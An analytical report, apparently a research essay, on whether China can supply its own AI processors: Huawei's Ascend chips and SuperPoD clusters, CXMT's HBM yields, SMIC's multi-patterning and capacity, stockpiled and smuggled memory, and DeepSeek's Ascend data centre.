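Beijing's behaviour is better evidence for the optimistic view. The government has encouraged companies to buy Chinese processors and has held up imports of Nvidia's H200, which officials would presumably allow if they thought the country was desperately short. However, they may have decided to accept a few years of shortage to guarantee customers for Chinese designers, so that China can supply itself later. In that case, the delays are not evidence that it already has enough processors.

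### Cambricon, T-Head and the others

Huawei was the largest Chinese supplier in 2025, with 812,000 units. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each, Hygon 83,000, MetaX 66,000 and Iluvatar CoreX 49,000.

Cambricon has the most ambitious known plan for 2026. It aims to deliver 500,000 processors, including up to 300,000 of its more advanced Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. It seems to be behind schedule. Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 in the first half of the year, according to IDC, and Cambricon would have had to ship 250,000 of those to be halfway to its target. Weak demand is probably not the reason, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders.

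Manufacturing is a more likely constraint. Only about 20% of the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon work. Cambricon also competes with Huawei for SMIC's advanced production lines, and with every other designer for HBM. Adding up the companies' plans would overstate what China can make, because some of them depend on the same factory capacity.

MetaX started mass production of its C600 in May 2026 and says the chip is made with an entirely domestic process. That probably means Chinese factories do all the work. Those factories could still use imported machines, so the C600 may not count as self-supply in the strict sense.

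### Large systems made from weak processors

When a company trains a large model, it divides the work among thousands of processors, which must constantly exchange results. Processors sit idle while they wait for data, so Huawei's strategy of connecting many weaker processors works only if the links between them are fast. Wang said that in clusters of ordinary servers, communication takes up more than 40% of training time.

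Nvidia connects 72 processors in a rack with copper cables. Each processor can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Data leaving the rack travels over another network, which carries only 100 gigabytes a second for each processor. Nvidia therefore relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks through a fast network, with copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. Each processor can send 400 gigabytes a second to any of the others, even when all of them are sending at once. That is less than half of what an Nvidia processor gets inside a rack, but four times what it gets between racks. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. If all of them had 384 processors, they would contain more than 384,000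 910Cs, but their sizes were not given.

The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can connect up to 8,192 processors. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair a full-speed connection, so it arranges them in layers:

- 64 processors share a rack.
- 16 racks make a pod of 1,024.
- Another layer of switches connects eight pods.

Neighbouring processors have short, direct connections, but data for a distant processor passes through several switches and over cables shared with many other processors. Suppose the cables leaving a rack can carry a quarter of what its 64 processors can send. Each processor gets its full speed if only a few send data out, but a quarter of that if all 64 do. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second in each direction is how fast a processor can put data into the network. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much of that data gets to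 the other side of the network.

Huawei also runs one protocol, UnifiedBus, across the whole system. Liao says that moving data from Nvidia's in-rack network to its wider network takes at least a microsecond, because the hardware has to translate between two protocols, while the equivalent step on UnifiedBus takes about 150 nanoseconds. A single protocol doesn't remove the effect of distance or shared cables, though, and Epoch AI points out that Huawei's current systems still keep separate networks for some kinds of traffic.

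Spreading work over more processors helps some workloads more than others. It suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Spreading out the experts gives the model more memory, and the messages between processors are small, so slow links do less harm. Workloads that move large amounts of data between distant processors would gain less.

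Huawei's most impressive figure comes from its own simulation, which compared two clusters of 100,000 processors, one made of systems with about 4,000 processors each and the other of servers with eight. Utilisation, the share of rated computing power that the training run uses, was 2.75 times as high with the larger systems. But the eight-processor servers are a weak baseline, because Nvidia's customers can buy racks of 72. The size of the gain is also hard to explain by faster communication between processors. If communication takes up 40% of training time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast, so either communication takes far more than 40% in the simulated servers or most of the gain has other causes.

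On paper, even Huawei's largest SuperPoD is fairly small by Nvidia's standards. The machine that Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 processors, according to 腾讯科技, and its rated speed on 4-bit numbers is about the same as two Nvidia racks with B300 processors. A full SuperPoD, with 8,192 processors, would equal about 17 racks. Huawei can connect many SuperPoDs into a larger cluster, and it is now installing and testing one with 256,000 processors.

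Better connections let Huawei get more out of each processor but don't increase its supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough to fill 39 SuperPoDs. If the 256,000-processor cluster consists of 950DTs, it would take 80% of that output.

### The earlier launch of the Ascend 960

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launches of the 960DT and 960PR, which it had planned for the fourth quarter of 2027. The 960DT, the version for training models and generating text, is now due three quarters earlier, and the 960PR one quarter earlier. Huawei still plans to launch the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

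Epoch AI probably overestimated the performance gap in 2027, because its forecast used the old launch date for Huawei's 960. It expected an Nvidia processor to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's that year, apparently assuming that Huawei would still be selling 950s. Its figures for 2028 imply that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is about nine times as fast as a 960, so the earlier launch could halve the gap expected in 2027. The gap would still be wider than today's, which is 6.75 times.

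Huawei has also announced the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which connects 4,096 of the new processors and performs 8 quintillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). At that rate, each processor is almost exactly equal to one H100. The system matches the total computing power of a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD with half as many processors, which should make it easier to build and program. Huawei had earlier announced a 960 system with 15,488 processors. It may be finding smaller systems more practical, or the larger one may come later.

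The new date may also matter less than it seems, because large deliveries of the 960DT could easily come much later in 2027. Wang said that the chip would be "ready" in the first quarter. Its predecessor, the 950DT, is only due to reach customers in quantity at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so Huawei would be introducing the 960DT almost immediately afterwards.

An earlier 960DT also would not necessarily increase China's total computing power. It is twice as fast as a 950DT but has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), compared with 96 or 144 for the 950DT. As long as memory is the scarcest part, Huawei would get fewer 960DTs than 950DTs from the same memory supply, and at best the same total speed. Xu acknowledged that there would be no progress in the 960 without progress in HBM.

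### Software, and what DeepSeek uses Ascend for

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Both supply the routines, called kernels, that carry out an AI program's arithmetic on the processor. The quality of this software strongly affects performance. In one test that Epoch AI cites, an Nvidia rack produced almost five times as many tokens per second with one program for running models as with another. Huawei released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

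Liao thinks the gap has nearly closed. Two years ago, he says, almost every researcher wrote models in PyTorch, a software toolkit, and relied on CUDA to run them efficiently. Models now consist of many small operations that PyTorch alone cannot run well, so leading companies write large kernels themselves, in new languages that depend less on CUDA. If they have to rewrite their code anyway, moving to Ascend takes less extra work than it used to.

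This is plausible for companies with engineers who can write kernels, but smaller companies that depend on ready-made software would benefit less. Huawei has also made the 950 easier to program by adding support for the execution method that CUDA uses, and users can now install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website. CANN has about 5,270 active developers a month, and 61% of its developers work outside Huawei. Epoch AI thinks these changes could start a cycle in which Chinese AI companies find faults, Huawei fixes them and more companies switch. It thinks this cycle has barely begun.

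DeepSeek's choices are a useful test of Ascend, because it has good reason to want the chips to work. It failed to train R2, meant as its next major release, on Ascends. It now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Together they would have the arithmetic speed of 80,000 H100s but memory bandwidth comparable to that of 160,000, which suits them to running models. DeepSeek plans to use them for running models and does not currently plan to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

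DeepSeek trusts Huawei's 950DT enough to build a major data centre around it, but its order is half as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all 950DT production in 2026. Huawei also has other customers to supply and is short of memory, so filling the order may take more than a year.

Other leading Chinese companies seem to divide their work in the same way. The Straits Times reports that they still train largely on Nvidia's processors and use more Chinese ones to run the finished models. Li (2026) describes a similar split in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

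Huawei says developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend. Its announcement does not name them, so it is hard to tell whether any is among China's best. If they are mostly small or specialised, they show that CANN can handle training, but not a run lasting months on tens of thousands of processors. Xu expects companies to train many models on the 950DT from 2027 and says early tests have gone well. If DeepSeek or another leading company trained its main model on the 950DT, that would be much stronger evidence than those 40 models.

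### Chinese models are only months behind

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, even though Chinese companies have far less computing power. If that continues, a large gap in processors may matter less than hardware comparisons suggest. Liao counts three or four Chinese companies in the world's top tier. Scarcity may even have helped them in one way, by giving them a strong incentive to get more out of the processors they have.

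This is good evidence that China can do a lot with limited computing power, but weaker evidence that it can do so with its own processors. Chinese companies trained their leading models mostly on Nvidia hardware, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese processors provided less than a third of the computing power available to these companies in spring 2026.

The true gap may also be larger than a comparison of released models would show. Xu pointed out that most Chinese models are open, so anyone can see how far they have come, while the leading American companies have more computing power and perhaps only they know how advanced their models are.

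A company can also have a nearly equal model but be unable to serve everyone who wants it. DeepSeek says a shortage of high-end computing power limits how many requests its V4-Pro service can handle, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). DeepSeek expects to cut the price considerably once Huawei delivers 950 SuperPoDs in large numbers.

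## Whether China can make the memory

Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 assumes that Chinese companies will be making many times more HBM by then. If they fall short, Huawei will have to use slower memory or keep relying on smuggled HBM.

### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM consists of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer prints memory dies on a wafer, etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper so signals and power can pass between layers. It then grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a hair, cuts it into dies, and stacks eight or twelve working dies, bonding them with solder bumps. Successive generations are called HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

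*China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only 35% of the HBM3 dies made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, pass the test before stacking, and that 70% of the stacks built from good dies work, so about 25% of its production is usable. HBM dies are harder to make than ordinary DRAM because they are larger and must meet stricter requirements. For the newer HBM3E, CXMT's yield is 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

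Taller stacks fail more often because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 70% of eight-layer stacks work and every layer is equally likely to fail, each layer succeeds about 96% of the time. At that rate, about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. The true figure is probably lower, since heat and warping get worse as stacks get taller. Even the leading companies have trouble with cracked dies in twelve-layer HBM4.

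Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four memory stacks, which provide 96 gigabytes with eight layers each or 144 gigabytes with twelve. Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship the 96-gigabyte version in 2026, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make eight-layer stacks in quantity.

### Why running a model takes so much bandwidth

A processor runs a language model in two stages. During prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters for each token but doing only about two arithmetic operations with each one.

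Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for every token and stores each in one byte. A 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds at the processor's rated speed. So the processor's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and making them faster would hardly speed up the model.

Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because reading the parameters once can produce a token for each of them. In this example, with about 125 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. But the processor must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, so memory often remains the limit.

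During prefill of a 4,000-token prompt, the processor still reads the parameters only once but does 4,000 times as much arithmetic. That arithmetic takes about 0.4 seconds, so faster memory would make almost no difference.

### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold Chinese companies 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign stacks they bought before the December 2024 controls took effect. An Ascend 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks.

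Epoch AI calculates what was left for 2026 as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Since a fifth of the packages failed, this used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

It then adds 150,000 processors, assuming that Huawei used some smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved part of the stockpile. That gives 430,000 910Cs for 2026, after which the stockpile is gone. The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the original purchases, which no one outside the trade knows exactly. The initial estimate of 280,000 would fall to 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stacks, and rise to 410,000 if it received 90%.

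The stockpile is also getting less useful. It is mostly eight-layer HBM2E, which is too slow for the 950DT and has too little capacity per stack, so Huawei can use it only in older processors.

If foreign supply had stopped completely in early 2025, Huawei could have kept making 910Cs for more than a year. In 2027, the same cut-off would probably reduce its output within months.

### What CXMT and XMC can make

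CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and it made a quarterly profit of 54.4 billion yuan, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). But very little of its output is HBM. The table below gives Wang and colleagues' estimates of how many wafers it can process a month.

| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
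|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Morgan Stanley also thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. The HBM figures are less certain, because CXMT currently has good commercial reasons not to make HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at current prices it is much more profitable. The prospectus for CXMT's share offering, which raised 66.6 billion yuan in July 2026, didn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the company to expand HBM production anyway, partly because they assume the government will push it to.

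Better yields could help as much as more wafers. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get 2.8 times as many stacks from the same number of wafers.

Much less is known about XMC. Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Other Chinese companies are building DRAM factories, including Swaysure in Shenzhen and JHICC in Jinjiang. These factories could produce HBM only if their owners also learned to stack dies. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm Citrini that China's total capacity, excluding Korean-owned factories there, will reach 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030.

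In a crisis, Beijing could order CXMT to use many more of its wafers for HBM. Patel and colleagues think that less than half of the company's capacity would be enough to make tens of millions of stacks a year. Even 10 million would equip 2.5 million 950DTs, before packaging losses. But CXMT would first have to install more machines for etching vertical holes through the dies and stacking them. The first additional processors would appear about five months after work on the wafers began. Diverting the wafers would also leave Chinese phone and computer makers with less memory.

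Making the memory would be much harder if China also lost access to foreign machines. The United States restricts some of the equipment for making the vertical connections, but CXMT can still buy etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Japanese companies also lead in machines for thinning wafers. CXMT stockpiled equipment in 2024, and Naura and two other Chinese companies are developing machines for assembling stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. CXMT could therefore probably keep its existing lines running for a while, but it would struggle to expand them.

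### How much Chinese HBM there was in 2026

Epoch AI's model has Huawei making about 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM in 2026. At four stacks each, they would need 960,000 working stacks, plus some for packages that fail.

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. A source told Reuters that in late October CXMT was sending samples to Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

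Both accounts could be right if "volume" means production on the scale of the Korean companies. A million stacks is not many by their standards, as Samsung shipped seven times as many to China in a single month. CXMT could also have made older HBM3 for Huawei earlier in the year without announcing it.

But the timing makes this hard to believe. Under Epoch AI's own assumption of a five-month delay, only wafers that CXMT started before August could end up in processors finished in 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3, and saw a growing chance that it would skip straight to HBM3E. If it did, very little of its HBM could have reached finished processors in 2026. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had 50%, 33% and 18% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter, which leaves no visible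 share for CXMT or anyone else.

The figure of 240,000 processors is therefore probably too high for 2026, perhaps by a lot. Correcting it would lower Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output only modestly, since these processors provide 120,000 of the estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents. The correction matters more for judging China's self-supply, because these are the only processors in the estimate with Chinese HBM. By 2028, a delay of a few months will matter less than whether CXMT has expanded as planned.

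Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself and calls it HiZQ 2.0. The brand name does not show who makes the memory, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named a manufacturer.

### The 950PR's slower memory

The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of slower memory called HiBL 1.0, which Huawei presents as another high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the processor shows memory modules too far from the dies to be HBM.

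In the example above, a 950PR would process the 4,000-token prompt as fast as a 950DT, in about 0.4 seconds. But its memory reads only 1.6 terabytes a second, so it would need 31 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token of the answer, 2.5 times as long as the 950DT. A company can use 950PRs for prefill with almost no loss of speed, but it needs processors with faster memory to generate the answers at a good speed.

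Counting processors overstates the 950PR's value as a substitute. The table below divides Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by memory source. Its last column multiplies the number of each type of processor by its bandwidth.

| Memory | Processors | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 43% | 31% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 14% | 25% |
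| Foreign HBM | 510,000 | 44% | 44% |

Without foreign HBM, Huawei would have lost a third of its processors but 44% of both its computing power and its bandwidth. Without Chinese HBM as well, it would have lost half its processors and more than two-thirds of its bandwidth.

If HBM ran out, Huawei could make up part of the loss by using dies meant for 950DTs in additional 950PRs, since both chips use the same dies. Chinese companies would then have plenty of capacity for reading prompts, and probably for other work that needs a lot of arithmetic, but they would have to generate text more slowly or for fewer users.

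### Huawei's custom HBM

Huawei is also designing HBM that doesn't follow industry standards. On 16 February 2027, its engineers will present a design at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in San Francisco. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that the design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4.

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each one, so a stack with more connections can use slower ones. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits a second per connection, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. If Samsung keeps HBM4's 2,048 connections, Huawei could match its bandwidth at 8.5 gigabits a second per connection. The lower speed would suit a company that can't get the fastest memory dies.

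To fit so many connections, Huawei joins copper directly to copper, a technique called hybrid bonding. It bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, so it can't discard bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer are good, 59% of the stacks will contain no bad dies. If only 35% are good, as Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM3, the share falls to about 0.5%. Spare circuits can rescue some faulty dies, but the method needs many more good dies per wafer than CXMT seems to be getting for HBM now.

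China has some useful experience in bonding wafers. YMTC, its main maker of flash memory, has for years built memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonded them together. Samsung has licensed YMTC's hybrid-bonding patents. EV Group of Austria, the leading supplier of machines for bonding whole wafers, can still sell them to China.

Huawei's design is still at the research stage. 王 writes that it is unclear whether the design is connected to the memory planned for Ascend processors, and TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) adds that no one has established how close it is to commercial production. SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to reach mass production only with HBM4E or HBM5. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic and think custom HBM will let Huawei and CXMT close the gap in bandwidth. Even so, this design is unlikely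 to provide much memory in 2027, so it would help little if foreign supply stopped soon.

### Rising prices and smuggled memory

Chinese chip designers sharply raised their prices in September 2026, which Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes to the soaring cost of HBM. The table gives the increases that 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* lists from the same report.

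| Processor | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | over 250,000 yuan | 20–50% in two months |
| Ascend 950PR | over 80,000 yuan | about a third since early 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | over 110,000 yuan | about a fifth since early 2026 |
| Cambricon 690 | not given | 20–30% in two months |

The 950PR probably contains no HBM, so an HBM shortage can't directly explain why its price rose by a third. Ordinary DRAM has also become much more expensive, and demand for Chinese processors is strong.

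Huawei's 950DT now costs about $37,000, nearly twice what Epoch AI assumed. It offers about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000, whereas Epoch AI estimated that the two were about equal. Chinese companies can't legally buy the B300, so Huawei can charge this much without losing many of them to Nvidia.

Smuggled memory has risen in price even faster. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year ago (summarised in Stan (2026), *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than 40% of the processor's price.

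These prices also suggest that estimates of how much HBM is smuggled into China may be too high. Epoch AI converts sellers' unusual revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, which fits the prices of a year ago. At $4,000 a stack, the same revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory. The sellers Epoch AI looked at may charge less than a broker in Shenzhen, but its figure of 80,000 processors with smuggled HBM in 2026 could still be well above the true number.

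Huawei seems to expect the shortage to continue. It has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and it has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both memory makers say they follow export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The article reporting this relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is stronger evidence that Huawei is short of HBM than of how much foreign memory Huawei can get.

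If the article is right, the 960DT would depend more on foreign memory than Huawei's 2026 processors do. Its 288 gigabytes are equivalent to eight twelve-layer stacks, the kind CXMT finds hardest to make. If smuggling stopped, Huawei would probably have to delay the 960DT, sell it with less memory or make far fewer units.

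## Whether China can make the processor dies without foreign machines

China can make the dies for its AI processors, and probably many more than Huawei can find memory for. But it makes them on imported machines, and there is no public evidence that a Chinese factory has made 7 nm-class chips in volume without those machines.

### How SMIC prints such fine circuits

A lithography machine, also called a scanner, shines light through a patterned plate called a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process for each layer of the chip. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be. SMIC's best scanners are immersion DUV machines, which shine 193 nm light through a thin film of water. In one exposure, they can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart, measured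 from centre to centre. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nm apart.

A factory can make finer patterns than its scanner allows by exposing the same layer several times. In the simplest method, it prints every second line, etches those, and then prints the others in the gaps. The two exposures must line up to within a few nanometres. For the densest layers, factories multiply the lines in a way that depends less on this alignment:

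1. Print temporary lines 128 nm apart.
2. Coat them with a thin film, then etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. Remove the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, so the walls are 64 nm apart.
4. Repeat the coating and etching on these walls to get lines 32 nm apart.

Further exposures cut the lines to the right lengths, and these exposures must still be precisely aligned. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, inferred from cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip that SMIC makes the transistors and the finest wires this way. The next two layers of wiring need only one round of doubling. TSMC's comparable process, N6, seems to need only one round for all its wiring.

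If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a scanner can process only a third as many wafers an hour for that layer, and the factory needs more machines for coating and etching. Each extra step can also leave defects or shift the pattern slightly, so fewer dies work.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A simple formula gives the share of dies that work:

*Y* = exp(−*D* × *A*)

Here *Y* is the yield, *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of defects per unit area. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that one defect ruins a die.

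SMIC does not publish its defect density. In Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield, *D* is 0.0026 per mm², or about one defect per 384 mm². The table applies that density to both of Huawei's dies, using a standard approximation for how many fit on a 300 mm wafer.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| *D* × *A* | 1.73 | 1.04 |
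| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies on a wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Processors per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5.7 | 12.6 |

Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, but Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s. Nearly all of that gain comes from better yield, because without defects the two designs would provide about the same computing power per wafer.

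Actual yields could be quite different. Designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, which raises the yield, but SMIC's defect density could be higher than in the example, which would lower it. The figures are, however, consistent with the reported yield of about 20% on Cambricon's largest dies.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that SMIC's newest process, N+3, will not be viable for data-centre processors because their dies are much larger than a phone chip's. But Epoch AI believes that Huawei uses N+3 for the 950. Low yields make dies expensive, but Huawei can afford that at current prices. Even if a wafer cost $20,000, the dies would add only about $800 to the cost of each 950, and the 950DT sells for about $37,000. TechInsights is probably right that yields are low, but too pessimistic about whether Huawei can sell the processors.

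### How many wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm-class nodes by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They considered these figures conservative.

Huawei would need only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If each wafer yields 25 processors and a fifth of the packages fail, making that many would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7% of the capacity. If the defect density were twice as high, it would take about 12,500 wafers a month.

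That is hard to reconcile with signs of a shortage. According to Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, limited capacity at SMIC is holding China back more than a lack of design skill. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC is raising prices and ran at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes its lines for ordinary chips. Phone chips use some of the advanced capacity, but 40 million Kirins a year would take only about 11,000 wafers a month at the yield in Epoch AI's example. SMIC's advanced capacity may therefore be smaller than Patel and colleagues thought, or its yields much lower. Memory still seems to be the tighter limit for Huawei, while smaller designers may also have trouble getting dies.

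Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that its spending on chipmaking machines rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that these factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. That does not seem to have happened yet for advanced chips, since James still described SMIC in August as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has also told SMIC to license its two newest processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong. If Hua Hong gets them working, a cut-off aimed only at SMIC would do less damage.

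### How SMIC's process compares with TSMC's

The transistor densities in the table are Ahmad and Wagner's, except for TSMC's N3P, which is from Epoch AI. The N+4 and N+5 figures are estimates of what SMIC could achieve without EUV.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Several generations old |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Future |
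| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Future |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Used for Nvidia's Rubin |

N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5, which Huawei used for a phone chip in 2020, before the US cut off its access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028, which would mean export controls had set Huawei back about eight years in density. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 will be harder to achieve than N+3 was, because more layers will need two rounds of doubling. N+5 would also require SMIC to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

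Density also overstates how good SMIC's process is. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on one watt. Huawei's designs account for part of the difference, but TSMC's newer processes also let chips run at lower voltages. For AI processors, worse efficiency means higher electricity use and more heat to remove.

### The dies that TSMC made

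Much of Huawei's apparent success in 2024 and 2025 may have depended on dies made in Taiwan. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through a shell company, Sophgo.

That was enough for every Ascend processor Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, without any dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 processors in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, Huawei needed just under 2 million working dies, or about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Even with those failures, it would have had about 400,000 dies left.

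Huawei's shipments in those years are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. SMIC may still have made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues thought it was making large numbers by 2025. Shipments of the 950 are a much better test, because its dies are a new design and cannot come from the old stockpile. Unless Huawei has found another way to use a foreign foundry, SMIC must be making the 950's dies.

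Huawei's systems contain other advanced chips. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has been making Huawei's data-centre CPUs and the switches that connect Ascends, again through shell companies, and that Huawei has stockpiled the switches. If TSMC's plants stopped, SMIC would have to make these chips too once the stockpiles ran out. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo, which now use TSMC, would also want SMIC to make their chips.

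### What a Chinese factory still imports

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies bought from ASML before restrictions took effect. SMIC makes even its N+3 chips with equipment it bought before 2022, along with some Chinese tools, according to Tom's Hardware. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

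SMIC does not publish a list of its machines and materials by country, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what share of an advanced line is Chinese-made. The table gives a rough picture of the main types.

| Input | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | ASML, Nikon | First machines due in 2026, still need testing |
| Machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Strong at 28 nm and above; AMEC says its tools can also make 5 nm-class chips |
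| Machines for inspection and measuring alignment | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | SiCarrier, a company linked to Huawei, is developing some |
| Advanced photoresists | JSR and other Japanese companies | Patents for similar chemicals |

The assessment of Chinese etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing tools comes from 3DTested. These tools matter a lot for 7 nm-class chips, because much of the extra work needed to multiply lines consists of coating and etching. But good etching machines can't make up for a scanner that prints in the wrong place, or for measuring equipment that misses the error.

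Chinese machines may also contain foreign parts. Patel and colleagues point out that China can still buy subsystems from companies in countries without matching controls, such as VAT, a Swiss maker of vacuum equipment. A US ban would not cut off the supply of Swiss parts for a Chinese etching machine, but a ban that Europe joined might.

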